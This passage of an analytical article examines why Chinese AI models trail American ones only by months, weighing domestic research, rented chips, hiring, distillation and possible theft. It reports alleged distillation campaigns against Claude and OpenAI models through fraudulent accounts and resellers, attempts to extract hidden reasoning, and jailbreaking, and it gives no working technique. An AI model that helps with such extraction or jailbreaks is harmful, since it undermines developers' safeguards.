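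Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index of ability averaged four months between January and May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

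The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lag. Tests also become too easy over time, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scores each generation of models against the best of its own time.

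All these figures compare publicly available models. American developers sometimes keep a stronger model to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Chinese developers may do the same. The figures also leave out how many chips a company has for serving customers and running experiments.

The size of a gap isn't enough to identify its cause. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leaders, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has far better access to chips. Moonshot may have better researchers, Amazon may have cared less about these tests, or Moonshot may have had help that Amazon didn't have.

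### Progress without theft

Some of China's progress clearly comes from its own research. Most of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had apparently never worked or studied abroad, and the company has published methods of its own, including one that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Other developers can test these methods. A company that published a stolen method would also risk the owner recognising it.

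Published work from abroad is just as easy to trace. In 2017 Google published a paper describing the transformer, the structure behind almost every language model. Meta later released model weights that anyone could build on, and DeepSeek used some of them to make smaller versions of its R1 model. Chinese companies now publish so many weights and methods that they can also learn quickly from one another.

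Hiring is legal too, and often public. In 2025 ByteDance recruited a senior Google researcher to lead its basic AI research. Outsiders can see where such people worked, but not whether they brought secrets with them.

Chips may matter more than any of these. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Moonshot could rent them without importing any. Since 19 November, American exporters have needed a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

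Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If so, renting chips overseas shortens that time by at least six months, about twice the gap that Raschka measured. Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to win sympathy, but it would also have reason to downplay it to investors.

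| Explanation | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research | Authors' careers and published methods | Unpublished experiments |
| Foreign papers and open weights | Citations and the structure of released models | Very little |
| Chips | Company filings, trade data and smuggling cases | Smuggled chips and rentals through intermediaries |
| Hiring | Publications and job announcements | What people remember from earlier jobs |
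| Distillation | Research papers, and the accusers' summaries of account records | How much the answers improved a model |
| Theft | Court records and companies' incident reports | Stolen ideas, which leave no mark on a finished model |

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers and train a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher.

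*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a typical project from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

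A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, and the student's developers can use the grades as rewards in training. The teacher's reasoning, meaning the steps it writes before its final answer, is the most valuable material because the student can learn from it how to approach a whole class of problems. OpenAI therefore hides its models' full reasoning from customers.

### The accusations of 2026

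In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reported. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, or less than 1%.

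Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the companies' questions with other customers' requests. The counts of those questions therefore depend on how well Anthropic could tell them from the other requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

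Anthropic had high confidence in its attributions. It said that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, but it did not publish the data. It also competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that it believes distillation undermines.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House, in its April memo on distillation, also accused mostly China-based actors of jailbreaking models, or tricking them into ignoring their restrictions. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, since at least late 2024.

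Moonshot faced two more accusations that month. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Anthropic connected the company with more than 23 million exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts since July to make its models repeat their hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from 4,000 accounts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

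The accused companies have left much of their public defence to others. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in November. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling reviewers of its R1 paper at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used in training would have included some AI-written text. The American agencies say R1 did learn by copying OpenAI's models, and neither side has published records that would settle the dispute.

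Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the accusations reflect American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

### How much distillation can add

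DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation with its own models in January 2025. It trained one medium-sized model on R1's answers and gave another of the same size a long course of trial-and-error training instead. The model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, and the other solved 47%. Distillation can therefore be a very cheap way to improve a smaller model at tasks with clear answers.

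Training on another model's answers is less useful for building a leading model from scratch. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but gained little on tasks that those answers did not cover. Such answers also make up a small share of the training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens from American models would have been less than 1% of the total. They could still matter in the last stages of training, where a few hundred thousand good examples can improve a model a lot.

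An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Recent delays give the official some support. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, one of The Business Times' sources said. The new chip rule had only just taken effect, so it can hardly explain the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Companies may prefer to blame American restrictions rather than their own technical problems, but the reports make it very likely that distillation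 helped.

### Espionage, breach of contract or neither

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Breaking these terms is normally a civil matter. A laboratory that buys access from a reseller may not have a contract with the developer, though opening accounts under false names could be fraud. Fortune (2026) describes the difficulty as deciding where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

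Ordinary distillation fits the Economic Espionage Act badly because an answer that a company sends to a customer is not a secret from that customer. Hidden reasoning fits better because OpenAI withholds it and tries to protect it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the people who extracted it meant to benefit the Chinese state or knew that they would.

The clearest link to the state comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation. It found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It is clear who benefits in such cases, but the researchers described their work in academic papers and patents, which spies would not normally do.

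Most of the alleged conduct is therefore better described as breach of contract, with possible fraud, than as espionage. In April a House committee approved a bill that would have the government list those responsible for such campaigns and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

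### What a stolen method is worth in months

If researchers everywhere keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, a stolen method is worth the time a laboratory would have needed to make the same improvement at the normal pace:

head start in months = 12 × ln(gain from the method) ÷ ln(normal gain per year)

If training efficiency normally triples each year and a stolen method doubles efficiency, the head start is about 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3).

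Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a slightly lower estimate, a factor of about 2.8 a year, which makes the head start about eight months. With the margin of error, the head start could be anywhere from roughly five to fourteen months, and the data behind the estimate end in 2023. If efficiency now improves tenfold a year, the same theft gives a head start of only 3.6 months.

Most thefts would probably save less than this. If a laboratory steals the method in January and gets it working in March, and a competitor publishes it in June, the theft benefits only models trained between March and June. After that, the laboratory is where it would have been without the theft, apart from what it learned or earned from those models.

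A shortage of chips can also reduce the gain, because some methods save a lot of computing power only in very large training runs. If the thief is limited to smaller runs, and the method improves their efficiency by 20% instead of doubling it, the head start falls to about two months. But three stolen methods that each raise efficiency by 30% would together give a head start of about nine months.

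Stealing a model's weights lets the thief catch up with its owner immediately. The thief therefore advances by roughly the gap between them at the time, or by more if the owner has not released the model. The advantage then shrinks as the owner releases better models.

### Two opposing cases

The best argument that theft has mattered is that it was easy and valuable and would have left few traces. An intruder read OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, Google missed almost a year of Ding's uploads, and Anthropic admits it could not stop the most capable states. One good method is worth about eight months, more than twice the gap Raschka measured, so a single successful theft could be the reason Moonshot is three months behind rather than eleven. Chinese laboratories are also good enough to use such a method quickly, like the recipients who gained most from earlier espionage.

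The opposing argument is that China's progress can be explained without espionage. Its researchers are skilled, they can read the same papers as everyone else, and rented chips and distillation may each have saved them months. Newcomers can catch up quickly without spying. The American company xAI, founded in 2023, had one of the best models in the world within two years, mainly by hiring experienced people and buying huge numbers of chips. Moonshot had fewer chips, but by then there was more published work for it to copy.

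The distillation campaigns are evidence against the theft of weights. A company that had Claude's weights could query the model privately as often as it liked. It would not need false accounts, resellers or, in Moonshot's alleged case, 23 million exchanges that Anthropic could watch. An intelligence service might have a copy that it does not share with companies, but that copy would not explain the companies' progress.

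This argument is convincing for weights but much less so for methods, because a laboratory that knew how Anthropic trained Claude would still want Claude's answers. Developers protected their methods poorly, so some have probably leaked to Chinese competitors. No public evidence shows that any Chinese model depended on a leaked method.

### What would settle the question

American developers could test for stolen weights themselves, because Chinese companies publish the weights of so many of their models. A model that has been copied and trained further usually keeps statistical patterns from the original. In 2025 an anonymous group cited such patterns as evidence that Huawei had based one of its models on one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. A match between a Chinese model and a closed American one would be strong evidence of theft. No American developer is publicly known to have found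 such a match.

The clampdown on chips and distillation partly tests the other explanations. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on. If the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai arrive late and the gap grows to a year, those tactics probably explained much of the earlier progress. If the models arrive on time, either Chinese research is stronger than American officials think, or the companies have found new suppliers, or they are getting secrets some other way. The two restrictions began within months of each other, so their effects will be hard to separate.

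Laboratory records would be more informative about methods. Researchers who discover something themselves leave records of months of failed attempts, whereas someone with a stolen recipe can start close to the right answer, as CXMT's engineers allegedly did. A defector, a lawsuit or a leak like i-Soon's could make such records public. Timing would also help, because a rival in another country might arrive at one of an American company's unpublished ideas by coincidence, but five within a year would be hard to explain innocently.

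A developer could also add a harmless but very unusual detail to an internal design document and check whether it later appears in a foreign model.
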